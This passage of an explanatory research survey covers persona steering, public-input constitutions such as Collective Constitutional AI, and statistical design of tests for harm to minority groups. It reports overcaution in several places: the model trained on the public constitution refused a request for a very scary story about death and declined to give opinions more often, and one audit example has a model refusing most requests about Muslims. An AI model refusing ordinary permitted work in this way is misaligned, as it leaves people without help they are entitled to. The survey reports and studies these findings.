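Some of that lead comes from the number of raters. Suppose a group is evenly split between two neighbouring ratings and a model predicts this perfectly. The match is 1 if many members rated the text, but only 0.875 if one did, because one person's rating is a single point on the scale. Many texts had only one Black or Asian rater, so even a perfect model would score lower for those groups. When Occhipinti and colleagues compared equal numbers of raters, the base models' gaps shrank a great deal and a few reversed. The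 racial gap also shrank in the instruction-tuned models, but white raters stayed ahead in every one.

Adding a profile brought base models closer to every group on average. In instruction-tuned models, it had almost no effect overall because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Profiles improved the match for white people, men, and people with a high-school education or a college degree, but reduced it for Black and Asian people, women, and people with graduate degrees. The largest overall loss was 0.033, for Black people. Models matched Black people's ratings less closely when asked to answer as a Black person than when given no profile.

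The harm was greatest for offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black people and by 0.035 for Asian people and for women. Combining two labels did more harm, lowering the match by 0.087 for Black women. Larger models matched people's ratings better overall, but profiles worked no better with them.

The paper describes this as a shift towards majority groups and away from minorities, which fits the results for race better than those for education. The match improved for people with only a high-school education, who are hardly a privileged group, and worsened for people with graduate degrees. The improvements also depended on wording. When an interview format had the model state the profile itself, instruction-tuned models matched all 16 groups less well than without a profile, including white people and men. The match for Black people worsened with both wordings, so that finding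 is firmer. The study excluded Hispanic and non-binary people because too few had supplied ratings.

Base models respond better to profiles, but they are still not better judges than instruction-tuned models. They started 0.077 behind and gained only 0.014 on average. The comparison suggests that something in tuning creates the uneven response, but it can't identify which stage is responsible because developers typically combine supervised examples with preference training.

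### An exaggerated difference or an imagined one

A lower match with a group's ratings does not by itself show that a model stereotyped the group. Suppose that, on an offensiveness scale from 0 to 1, all raters average 0.30, Black raters average 0.35, and a model without a profile gives 0.40. If a profile raises the model's rating to 0.45, it has added the real difference of 0.05 between Black raters and all raters, but its distance from Black raters has doubled from 0.05 to 0.10. The model represented the group's difference correctly, but its rating without the profile was already above both averages.

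In the offensiveness test, profiles tended to raise instruction-tuned models' ratings, moving them further from the human ratings, and the models whose ratings rose most lost the most accuracy. For politeness, the models' ratings had started too low, so a similar increase brought them closer to the human ratings whether or not it reflected the group's views.

The better test of stereotyping compares the change a profile caused with the real difference between the group and all raters. The table shows this comparison for offensiveness, on the same 0-to-1 scale.

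| Group | Real difference from all raters | Change in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

The models exaggerated a real difference for Black people by about half. Women rated the comments almost exactly as everybody else did, but the models' scores portrayed them as more easily offended. Asian raters gave lower politeness scores than average, but adding an Asian profile raised the models' scores.

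These shifts are small, since one step on the five-point scale is 0.25. They could still matter if developers used such models in place of real raters. A developer who used a profile to simulate Black or female raters would be training on the model's predictions of their ratings. The data would look more diverse but contain no judgements from the people it was meant to include.

### Building a population out of imagined people

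Some methods steer a model towards many groups and then merge the results. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) combines a large general model with several small ones, each trained on text from a particular community. A developer can add a community by adding a model, but only if enough of that community's writing is available. According to the paper, collecting such text may be difficult, and people who belong to several communities pose a further challenge.

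*Demographic Pluralism* estimates how a country would answer a question without needing community text or survey answers. A language model first chooses which characteristics matter, such as religion or education. The method then lists every combination of them and estimates each combination's share of the population by multiplying the separate shares, which assumes that characteristics such as religion and education are unrelated. The language model removes combinations it rates as implausible. For each remaining one, it describes a typical person and up to three opinions that person might hold. Finally, it predicts an answer from each opinion, and the method averages the predictions.

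On survey questions from 131 countries, this reduced the error by 8 to 26 percent compared with *Modular Pluralism*, depending on the language model and the set of questions. The error is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the distributions of predicted and real answers, which is 0 when they are identical and grows as they diverge. Giving every combination equal weight worked slightly better than weighting by population, because the predictions for larger groups tended to be worse. The paper says explicitly that this result doesn't make equal weighting a general rule of fairness.

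Most of the improvement over naming only the country came from using several opinions rather than from demographics. When the researchers removed the demographic groups but kept the varied opinions, 59 to 71 percent of the improvement on the full set of questions remained, depending on the model. When they kept the groups but used only one opinion for each, two of the four models did barely better than with the country's name alone. Averaging almost any set of varied opinions helps because real opinion is usually divided, while a model that answers once tends to put too much weight on a single option.

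The table shows the error for richer and poorer countries when Mistral-7B makes the predictions. The researchers ranked countries by income and human development.

| Countries' resources | All questions, *Modular Pluralism* | All questions, *Demographic Pluralism* | Health and environment, *Modular Pluralism* | Health and environment, *Demographic Pluralism* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.338 | 0.285 | 0.354 | 0.297 |
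| Medium | 0.320 | 0.284 | 0.351 | 0.334 |
| Low | 0.327 | 0.298 | 0.372 | 0.359 |

The newer method had a lower error at every level. Across all questions, the difference in error between the best- and worst-served countries also fell slightly, though the poorest countries replaced the richest as the worst served. On health and environmental questions, the error fell by 16 percent for the richest countries but only 3 percent for the poorest, so the gap between them grew from 0.018 to 0.063.

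The researchers also checked predictions for individual demographic groups against survey records, which covered 79 percent of the groups. For these groups, generating several opinions per group instead of one reduced the average error by 30 percent. The researchers did not publish separate results for ethnic or religious minorities.

The step that removes implausible combinations can leave out parts of a minority. In the paper's example, a question about Germany's influence in the European Union as seen from Belgium, only four Muslim groups remain out of 29, all of working age and without college-level education. Muslims who have a college-level education or are aged 65 or over are therefore left out. By the method's own population estimates, the missing groups make up about 59 percent of Belgium's Muslims.

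Because every group is weighted equally, those four groups receive 14 percent of the total weight, more than twice the share of Muslims in the method's population data. Muslims would therefore appear overrepresented, but the model would have reduced them to the younger and less educated people it expected to find. In a second example, about protecting the environment in Pakistan, all 11 imagined opinions come from Muslims, and the country's Christians and Hindus are missing. The prediction was still very accurate for Pakistan as a whole, which shows how little minorities affect a national average. The paper warns that the filter can exclude real minority groups and that the invented people may reproduce stereotypes.

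### Real answers or only a label

These studies seem to disagree about steering largely because they give the model different information. A model trained on a group's survey answers can learn where the group differs from others, and by how much if the data include more than the group's most common answer. A model given only a label must rely on what it already associates with the group.

*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tests both methods on the same models and groups. A label in the prompt raised the average match from 39.8 to 40.9 percent, while DPO on real answers raised it to 47.1 percent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to labels, because the prompt told the model to keep in mind that the *user* belonged to the group, not to answer as a member. But Zhao and colleagues also found that tuning a model on a group's answers worked better than describing the group in the prompt, and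 some of their prompts did ask for the group's own view. The answers helped only when used for training. When the researchers listed some of them in the prompt instead, the match fell below that of the unsteered model.

The questions differ too. Americans divide by party on many of the subjects Pew asks about, so a model has a strong pattern to learn. In the ratings of offensive comments, no racial or gender group in the table differed from the average by more than about a fifth of a point on the five-point scale. A model can easily overshoot a difference that small, in which case leaving out the label may be more accurate.

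The measures also treat less popular answers differently. Suppose 55 percent of a group chooses one answer and 45 percent another. A model that assigns 100 percent probability to the first answer gets full marks if only the most popular answer counts, but loses marks under the measure that Occhipinti and colleagues used, which also counts the 45 percent. Models steered by DPO could therefore serve a group's majority better while portraying the group as more united than it is. The researchers who trained them do not claim to have reproduced disagreement within groups.

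The best evidence of harm to racial minorities comes from labels, while the best evidence of gains comes from training on real answers from groups defined by politics, gender and class. The missing test, training on real answers from racial groups, would be easy to run because the data already exist. Zhao and colleagues drew Black, white, Asian and Hispanic groups from the same collection of Pew surveys that *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* used.

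## Training on principles chosen by the public

A developer can ask people to propose and vote on written rules, then train a model to follow the winning rules. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, did this with about a thousand Americans. The resulting model gave less stereotyped answers than a model trained on the developer's own rules. This is the clearest case in which broader input coincided with less stereotyping.

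The experiment used Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The method replaces part of the human feedback with a list of principles, called a constitution. For each prompt, a grader model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "Choose the response that is most friendly". Training then uses these choices as it would use human comparisons. Ordinary human feedback still taught the models to be helpful, so the public's principles shaped only part of their behaviour.

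### From 1,127 suggestions to 75 principles

The researchers recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. They couldn't match the sample by race because the survey company's tools didn't track it. They also admitted only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, since pilots without this filter produced a lot of off-topic text.

Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 example statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicate, nonsensical, hateful and irrelevant statements, which left 275.

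Polis used the votes to place each participant on a two-dimensional map of opinion, and a clustering algorithm divided the participants into two groups, one of 708 people and one of 386. The total of 1,094 is more than 1,002, probably because it includes participants whom the researchers later removed as invalid. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a blog post about the project, says that its chart of the two groups uses the raw data.

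The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\mathrm{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g} P(\text{agree}\mid g,s),\qquad P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)\approx\frac{A_g+1}{V_g+2}.$$

Here $A_g$ is the number of people in group $g$ who agreed with statement $s$, and $V_g$ is the number who voted on it. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* recommends the added 1 and 2, which pull the estimate towards one half when a group has cast few votes. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. The table applies this cut-off to four imaginary statements.

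| Agreement in larger group | Agreement in smaller group | Overall agreement | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 76% | 0.38 | No |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.64 | No |
| 99% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | No |
| 90% | 85% | 88% | 0.77 | Yes |

Three-quarters of all participants support the first statement, but the smaller group's opposition keeps it out. The third has slightly more support overall than the fourth but still fails. A statement with equal support in both groups needs about 85 percent in each to pass. If one group supports a statement unanimously, support in the other must still reach 72 percent.

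How strict this rule was depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's constitution. If the constitution had contained more, the cut-off would have been lower and dissenters would have had less protection.

### Whom the rule protects

If everyone in the larger group supports a statement, about 107 opponents in the smaller group, a tenth of all participants, can block it. If the opponents are spread evenly over both groups, it takes about 164. The rule therefore gives the most power to people whose views on many subjects place them in the smaller group.

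A small demographic group has much less power. Suppose a religious minority makes up 3 percent of participants, about 33 people, and all of them reject a statement that everyone else accepts. If they are spread evenly across the two clusters, the statement scores $0.97^2$, or 0.94. Even if all 33 are in the smaller cluster, it scores 0.91 and passes easily.

A group of 33 people could block a statement only if the algorithm gave them a cluster of their own. At the average of 34 votes per person, they would together cast about four votes on each of the 275 statements. If all four were disagreements, the group's estimated agreement rate would be $1/6$, low enough to block any statement. The Computational Democracy Project says the measure lets even one small, united group stop a statement, but that results can vary greatly with how the groups are drawn.

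The rule also lets a group block a principle but not add one. If a minority badly needs a principle and most other people pass on it, the principle fails. Opponents of a protection can veto it as easily as the people it protects can veto a principle that insults them.

This may have affected two of the researchers' own example statements, neither of which reached the final constitution. One said that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and the other that it should address historical injustices and systemic biases. Caputo (*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, 2026) notes that the two opinion groups strongly disagreed about the first. An example statement about respecting non-Western perspectives is also missing from the constitution.

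The process also rejected an opposing statement, that AI should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Huang and colleagues list it among those with low overall agreement. Participants did not agree to give disadvantaged groups priority, but they did agree on broader principles against racism and sexism, for equal treatment, and for acceptance of people of different races, ages, religions, sexual orientations and economic backgrounds.

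People can agree on such broad wording and still disagree about what it means. One voter may think that treating everyone equally rules out a joke about a religion, while another may think it requires joking about all religions alike. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

### Less stereotyping, but a looser match with opinions

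The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's, which they called the standard constitution. Everything else was the same, including the pretraining data, the prompts and the random seeds. The two models did equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics.

The researchers measured stereotyping with BBQ, the test in which "unknown" is the right answer unless the text gives enough information to answer. The public model had a lower bias score on all nine of the test's dimensions, which include race, religion and age. The reduction was largest for disability and physical appearance. Anthropic describes the overall difference as "clear but small". The public model also scored lower on six of the nine than Claude Instant 1.2, a released model of the same size, though that model had product features that make the comparison less exact.

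Lower scores on nine dimensions are not nine independent confirmations, because they all come from the same pair of models, each trained once. A single change in behaviour could lower every score. BBQ's standard bias score for questions without enough information is

$$(1-\text{accuracy})\times\left(2\cdot\frac{\text{stereotyped answers}}{\text{all answers other than "unknown"}}-1\right).$$

Suppose a model names someone in 20 percent of these questions, and three-quarters of those answers fit the stereotype. Its score is $0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.10$. If it learns to name someone only 10 percent of the time, the score falls to 0.05, even if three-quarters of those answers fit the stereotype. This is an improvement for the people the model no longer accuses, but the lower score doesn't show that the underlying association has weakened.

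Some evidence suggests that the public model became more reluctant to commit to an answer. On OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers with Pew survey responses, it matched every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, 2 to 3 percentage points less well than the standard model did. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. That reluctance could explain both its lower bias score and its weaker match with every group's views.

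The public model was sometimes less evasive than the standard model. When the researchers asked whether the moon landings were faked, it explained the evidence that they were real, while the standard model said it had no view. But the public model refused to write a very scary story about death, while the standard model wrote one. One of the public principles is to choose the "least scary" response.

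The public model scored slightly worse for every political group on OpinionQA, the measure of unequal service used in earlier sections, and the gap between groups barely changed. But OpinionQA is a poor fit here because participants had voted for impartiality. Many of them may have wanted a chatbot that doesn't express opinions, and such a chatbot would score poorly on OpinionQA.

Direct comparisons by human raters are more relevant. For each pair of models, raters chatted with both at once and chose the better reply, 500 times in all. They found the public and standard models about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the two differed by 22 Elo points, a gap at which the higher-rated model wins about 53 percent of comparisons. The paper's text says the standard model did better, but the table labels the same scores "harmfulness", so it is unclear which model did better. The researchers didn't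 report these ratings by the raters' race, religion or politics, so the results cannot show whether any minority preferred the public model.

### More voices or different principles?

The experiment shows that the 75 sentences used to train the model made a difference to its bias. The reduction in bias is usually attributed to more people having a say, but the public influenced the model only through these sentences, and a single employee could have written the same ones. That leaves the question of why the public process produced them.

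Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) sets out both lists, which share about half their ideas. The standard list has a principle that favours answers with fewer stereotypes and harmful generalisations about groups, and four about avoiding offence to people from non-Western or poorer societies. The public list doesn't mention stereotypes, yet the model trained on it had the lower bias score.

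The public list places more emphasis on impartiality. Under its principles, the model should give answers that are fair, balanced, objective and grounded in facts, and should admit that it doesn't have definite answers. One principle is that the model should not provide information without high confidence that it is valid. This is close to an instruction for passing BBQ, where the typical mistake is to name a culprit without evidence.

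This principle started as one of the researchers' own example statements. At least nine of the 75 principles, including three about equality and discrimination, repeat or incorporate one of these examples. Huang and colleagues think the examples probably didn't change the outcome much, because only the first voters were especially likely to see them. Participants still had to approve each example, but they didn't come up with it themselves.

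The principle on disability is the best evidence that consulting more people helps. Participants submitted three statements asking the AI to be accessible to disabled people or to understand them. The researchers merged these into one principle, which has no counterpart in Anthropic's list, and disability was one of the two dimensions where bias fell most. The public seems to have noticed something the developer had missed. But bias about physical appearance also fell sharply, and no principle mentions appearance, so a matching principle can't be the whole explanation.

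A later experiment found no such benefit. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) used language models to draft two constitutions of ten principles each. They based one only on annotators' choices between answers. Half the principles in the other came from annotators' written reasons for their choices, and half from PRISM participants' descriptions of how AI should behave. The researchers grouped these descriptions in a way meant to keep people with different values represented.

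They then trained a copy of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, on each constitution. On BBQ questions that don't give enough information to answer, the two models had almost identical bias scores, 0.063 for the one trained with the participants' values and 0.061 for the one trained without them. Both models correctly answered "unknown" to fewer than 8 percent of these questions, so neither had learned to withhold judgement.

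The two models' longer answers differed in a way that BBQ did not detect. The researchers gave both models 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful replies and sorted the replies by theme themselves. They found discriminatory content in 6 percent of replies from the model trained without the participants' values and in none from the model trained with them. Slurs appeared in 3 percent of the first model's replies and in none of the second's. The numbers are small, but they suggest that training on public values can reduce demeaning language without changing a BBQ score.

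The two experiments differ in the model, the number of principles and the way people contributed, so their results don't contradict each other. Together they make it hard to argue that public input reliably reduces stereotyping. Huang and colleagues compared only one public constitution with one baseline, and another sample of Americans might have produced a list with less about impartiality or nothing about disability. The experiment may also have understated the public list's potential effect, because both models were trained on the same set of prompts. Anthropic calls using the same prompts "likely a mistake", since some of the public's principles may have had little to do with them.

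### Is consensus still majority rule?

Caputo objects that the process is "a kind of rule by the majority", because the winning principles govern the model even when it is talking to someone who rejects them. Group-aware consensus partly addresses this, since a bare majority cannot pass a principle, and every winning principle had the support of at least 72 percent of each opinion group. But the objection still applies to people who are too few or too scattered to affect either group's rate of support.

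Another reply is that somebody has to choose the principles, and without a public process a few employees would do it. Huang and colleagues point out that every participant had an equal chance to propose statements and vote. That is a good argument for the result's legitimacy, but an equal vote can still produce principles that suit a minority badly.

A different formula might help. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) criticises Polis for relying on a single division of the participants, which can miss other important ones. It contrasts Polis with Remesh, where organisers usually name the groups in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians, and score a statement by its lowest rate of agreement in any group. This applies the idea of the max-min objective to votes on statements.

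The minimum also works better with a long list of groups. If 85 percent of every group agrees, the product of their agreement rates is 0.72 with two groups but only 0.20 with ten, while the minimum stays at 0.85. A developer could therefore list ten racial and religious groups and require, for example, 70 percent agreement in each. But collecting enough votes from each group is difficult. If only four members of a group vote on a statement, one careless vote changes the group's rate by 25 points and could decide whether the statement passes.

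Blair and colleagues propose using every statement as a dividing line. To score statement $x$, their pairwise disagreement measure takes each of the $m$ statements $y$ in turn and separates the people who approve of $y$ from those who don't:

$$B(x)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_y 4\,w_y(1-w_y)\,a_{x\mid y}\,a_{x\mid \bar y}.$$

Here $w_y$ is the share of people who approve of $y$, and the two $a$ terms are the approval rates for $x$ on each side of the line. The score is high when people who disagree about many other things all approve of $x$. In tests on real votes, this measure was much less sensitive to missing votes than the one Polis uses.

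It would do little for a very small group, however. The factor $4w_y(1-w_y)$ is 1 when a statement divides people evenly but only 0.12 when it separates 3 percent from the rest, and that weight applies only to the few statements on which the group differs from everyone else.

Participants could also be asked to choose principles for AI without knowing whether they will be advantaged or disadvantaged. Nautilus' *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI* describes experiments that did this, based on the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, and in which people more often chose principles that favour the worse off. This could protect a disadvantaged minority even if few of its members took part, though the other participants would still have to know what that minority needs.

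Caputo suggests letting people set the values of the AI they use, or using juries like those of Gordon and colleagues. Personal settings would free dissenters from the majority's principles but would not help people demeaned by the output of someone else's model.

### Other exercises in public input

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported a larger international effort. About 1,000 people in 19 countries, all able to read English, each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. OpenAI compared their rankings with those of a reasoning model that applied its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings matched about 80 percent of the time. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. After an internal review,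 OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals and rejected or postponed others.

An average of 80 percent could hide a poorly served minority. If 95 percent of participants agreed with the Model Spec 82 percent of the time and the other 5 percent agreed 42 percent of the time, the average would be 80 percent. OpenAI published the participants' overall demographics but no agreement rates by group, and did not test whether the changes affected stereotyping. It focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements to future research. It released the data, so other researchers could check for differences between the larger groups.

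Meta has sponsored Community Forums, in which members of the public discuss policy questions in small groups. The Behavioural Insights Team ran one with Stanford University about principles for AI chatbots and concluded that such forums can produce concrete recommendations. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, the attitudes of people who used AI and people who didn't moved closer together at a forum with 166 small groups. Such convergence could be good or bad for a minority, because it can happen when the larger side learns something or when the smaller side gives way.

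Researchers have also begun to use the public constitution to evaluate models. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) tests a way of making the raters in preference data resemble the US adult population. The researchers generated 40 questions for each of the constitution's 75 principles and had an AI judge rank the trained models' answers. Only one principle mentions disability. It accounts for 40 of the 3,000 questions, the same number as the principle asking for the response that is "more convenient", so a model could do well on this test while failing disabled users.

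The organisers of these exercises did not report how their results differed between racial or religious groups. Huang and colleagues chose not to break down their data by demographic group, citing privacy and the risk of claiming to speak for particular groups. They add that such an analysis might greatly help ensure that marginalised people are adequately represented.

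## How to design a test that would detect harm to a minority

The first step towards detecting harm to a minority is to break results down by race or religion, which the organisers of the public-input exercises did not do. A test that reports on every group can still miss the harm if it has too few raters, compares the trained model with the wrong alternative or relies on judges who overlook the problem.

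### Report each group's level as well as the gap

Wu and Bodhwani show that an average can hide large errors for each group. In their invented example, two equally large groups choose an option at rates of 0.8 and 0.2, but a model predicts 0.2 for the first and 0.8 for the second. Its overall rate of 0.5 matches the population's, yet its rate for each group is off by 0.6. In the reward model audits, opposite stereotypes also cancelled out in the average.

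Gains for the majority can also offset a minority's losses in the average. If a new training method raises the model's match with 90 percent of users by 2 points and lowers it by 10 points for the other 10 percent, the average still rises by 0.8 points.

The gap between groups is also unreliable as a single measure. Suppose a pooled model matches the larger group's preferences 80 percent of the time and the smaller group's 60 percent. Method A changes those scores to 62 and 60, and method B changes them to 88 and 65. Method A nearly closes the gap, but only by serving the larger group worse. Method B serves both groups better, although it widens the gap by 3 points. Philosophers call the first result levelling down, and *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that enforcing equality between groups has created avoidable harm for everyone. Readers can tell the two methods apart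 only if researchers publish each group's score before and after training.

Chance also inflates the gap, because the highest and lowest scores are partly the luckiest and unluckiest ones. Suppose a model serves ten groups equally well, with a true match of 80 percent, and researchers collect 50 ratings from each group. On average, the best and worst groups will appear about 17 points apart. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, simulated six common summaries of group differences and found that all of them exaggerate. Their remedy is to measure the variance between groups and subtract what chance would produce:

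$$\max\left(0,\;\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k}(Y_k-\bar Y)^2-\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\frac{Y_k(1-Y_k)}{n_k}\right).$$

Here $Y_k$ is the observed match for group $k$, based on $n_k$ ratings, and $K$ is the number of groups. If the ten groups' scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, about 2 points would remain after the correction. Confidence intervals made by resampling the data need a further correction, because resampling adds chance variation a second time. In a standard dataset on incomes, the uncorrected intervals ruled out that a model identified high earners equally well in every racial and age group. When Lum and colleagues applied both corrections, the intervals no longer ruled this out.

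Chance can also make a group seem to improve. In the example with ten equally served groups, the lowest-scoring group would look about 9 points worse off than it was. If researchers chose that group to help and collected new ratings after training, it would seem to gain about 9 points even if the training did nothing. To avoid this, they can name the groups in advance, or choose them using half of the data and measure them on the other half.

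### How many ratings a group needs

For a proportion near one half, the 95 percent margin of error on $n$ independent ratings is $1.96\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is about 14 points for 50 ratings. Comparing two groups, or two models within one group, takes far more. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent power, meaning that the test would detect a real difference four times out of five. For a difference of $\delta$, each side of the comparison then needs about

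$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\cdot\frac{2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

ratings, where $p$ is the typical proportion. A 5-point difference near one half requires about 1,570.

| Ratings per group | Margin of error for one group, in points | Smallest difference detectable with 80 percent power, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 14 | 28 |
| 100 | 10 | 20 |
| 400 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,570 | 2.5 | 5 |

With 50 ratings on each side, a test would miss a real 10-point loss about five times out of six, so a finding of "no significant difference" would be almost no evidence that the method is safe. To show that a method does not harm a group, researchers need a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any loss that matters.

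These figures assume independent ratings, but ratings from the same person tend to be similar. If each person gives $m$ ratings with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the total number of ratings has to grow by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten ratings per person and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 300 people per group instead of 157.

Testing whether a gap has widened is even harder, because it means comparing two changes, each with its own error. Detecting a 5-point change in the gap takes about 3,140 independent ratings per group per model if each model has separate raters. If the same people judge both models on the same prompts, and training alters only 20 percent of their judgements, about 1,260 pairs of ratings per group are enough.

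A representative sample would need about 52,000 people to include 1,570 from a group that makes up 3 percent of the population, so a study has to recruit members of small groups deliberately to reach these numbers.

### Intersections such as older Black women

Each characteristic added to a group's definition makes the group smaller. If 13 percent of a population is Black, half are women, 17 percent are 65 or over, and these characteristics are unrelated, a survey of 5,000 people would include about 55 older Black women. Real groups can be much smaller. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 diabetes patients. The sample included 2,689 women, 620 of them over 80, but only six of those 620 were Hispanic. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, gender and ethnicity had fewer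 than 25 patients. Researchers often drop such groups or merge them into "other", as in the DICES dataset.

Herlihy and colleagues instead estimate all the groups together. Their regression predicts each group's score from its age, gender and ethnicity, plus an adjustment for that particular combination:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\,\theta}\;\sum_a \frac{1}{\sigma_a^2}\big(\theta_0+\theta\cdot\phi^a-Z_a\big)^2+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

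For group $a$, $Z_a$ is the observed score, $\sigma_a^2$ is its sampling variance, and $\phi^a$ lists the group's characteristics. The penalty $\lambda$ pulls every adjustment towards zero unless the data support it. With no penalty, each group keeps its own noisy score, while a very large penalty gives all groups the same score. With a moderate penalty, the estimate for older Hispanic women also uses data from other women, other older people and other Hispanic people.

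In tests on the patient data, this was much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. The confidence intervals were up to 20 percent narrower. A 20 percent reduction is roughly what 56 percent more patients would give, so the six women would count as about nine.

Pooling estimates can't reveal a harm that occurs only at the intersection of groups, such as among Black women. Suppose a model matches white men's preferences 80 percent of the time, and white women's and Black men's 75 percent. If the effects of race and gender simply add up, the match for Black women should be 70 percent. If the true figure is 55 percent but the study has only six Black women, a regression that pools estimates will still give a figure close to 70. Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether adding terms for combinations of traits improves the regression's fit,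 but detecting this 15-point shortfall would take about 350 ratings from each of the four groups. Homan and colleagues had between 60 and 104 raters per conversation across all groups.

Some measures of intersectional bias also become unreliable when outcomes are rare. *Differential fairness* depends on the ratio between groups' outcome rates, so it becomes infinite if one group's rate is zero, even if another's is only 1 in 40. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) used it on questions about race and class that a model should answer with "unknown". The measure was infinite for every model except Llama-3, the model that often failed to answer "unknown". A measure based on differences was close to zero for all of them. The paper also notes that there is no agreed threshold above which a model counts as unfair.

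### What to compare the trained model with

The most basic control is the same model before training, because a model that is still biased may be less biased than it was. The comparison also has to show whether the change went in the right direction. *Benchmarking Pluralistic Alignment Through Persona-Conditioned Behavioral Evaluation* reports that some models' answers drift by almost 12 percent when they receive personas of different backgrounds, but drift doesn't measure accuracy. If 60 percent of a group chooses an answer and the model starts at 50, a 12-point rise cuts the error from 10 points to 2, while a 12-point fall raises it to 22. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend measuring the distance between the model's answers and the group's real answers with and without steering, and taking the difference.

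The test should also compare a method for several groups with a pooled model trained on the same data. Otherwise, researchers may credit the method with an improvement that came from better data. In the simulations, better data accounted for much of MaxMin-RLHF's apparent lead.

Giving every group the same number of comparisons shows whether some groups' preferences are harder to learn. A study should also train on a mix that reflects the population, because in ordinary practice small groups supply less data. Researchers can measure noise by training each model several times and by training on randomly assembled groups that have no real differences.

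### Prompts and refusals

When a prompt reveals who is asking, a test mixes how well the model's usual answers suit a group with how the model reacts to the group's identity. Prompts that reveal no identity measure only the usual answers. Pairs of prompts that differ only in a name, a dialect or a stated identity then measure the reaction. A test needs both sets, since identity-free prompts in standard English would never have exposed the reward models' errors on African American Language. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend questions on which the groups agree, because a model that invents differences there is exaggerating stereotypes.

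The result of a test can depend on the type of prompt. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to write about Muslim and Christian men and women in four jobs, and counted the answers that contained stereotyped keywords. The highest rate among the four groups was 23 percent in stories, 13 percent in notes on workplace incidents, 6.5 percent in descriptions of job applicants and 4 percent in personnel memos. An auditor who tested only memos and flagged rates above 5 percent would have passed the model.

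Vladimirova and colleagues also object that many audits discard refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 percent of requests about Muslims and 5 percent of those about Christians, and stereotypes people in 10 percent of its answers about each group. An audit that discards refusals would show equal treatment. An audit that counts refusals as harmless would show stereotyping in 6 percent of the requests about Muslims and 9.5 percent of those about Christians, so the model would appear to treat Muslims better even though it refuses requests about them eight times as often. Reporting refusals separately avoids both mistakes.

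### Members of the group as judges

Testing for unequal service requires asking the group's own members, whose judgement also matters when testing for stereotyping. *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending* (2024) compared disabled people's ratings of ableism with those of four AI models. Gemini's ratings were too low overall, Claude's were too high, and GPT-4's and Llama's were consistent with disabled people's. But one comment, written in capitals, called a word for people with dwarfism a slur. Disabled people gave the comment an average ableism rating of 1.33 because it objects to the slur, while Llama gave it 6.0 and Claude 6.6. Using a model that makes this mistake to train or test a chatbot would penalise the chatbot for repeating the group's own complaint.

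Members of a group also disagree with each other, so several of them should judge each answer, and the results should include how much they disagreed.

### When a model can stand in for people

AI judges are far cheaper than human ones, and they can be reliable when judging what an answer says rather than how it comes across. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a human annotator and Claude Opus 4.8 separately classified 720 responses by whether they favoured a privileged person, a marginalised person or neither, and agreed on 711 of them.

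A model that judges questions of taste or offence needs a formal check against human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one that requires at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and compares how well that rater and the model each agree with the remaining raters. The model passes if it does about as well as the rater, or better, in at least half of these comparisons, with some allowance for its lower cost.

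That procedure needs the same people to rate every item. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed this requirement:

1. Draw a random sample of items, with repeats allowed, and three human ratings of each.
2. Replace one of the three ratings with the model's.
3. Measure how much the raters agree, beyond chance, before and after the replacement.
4. Repeat many times. The model passes if, in at least 95 percent of the repetitions, the replacement adds less than 10 percent to the disagreement.

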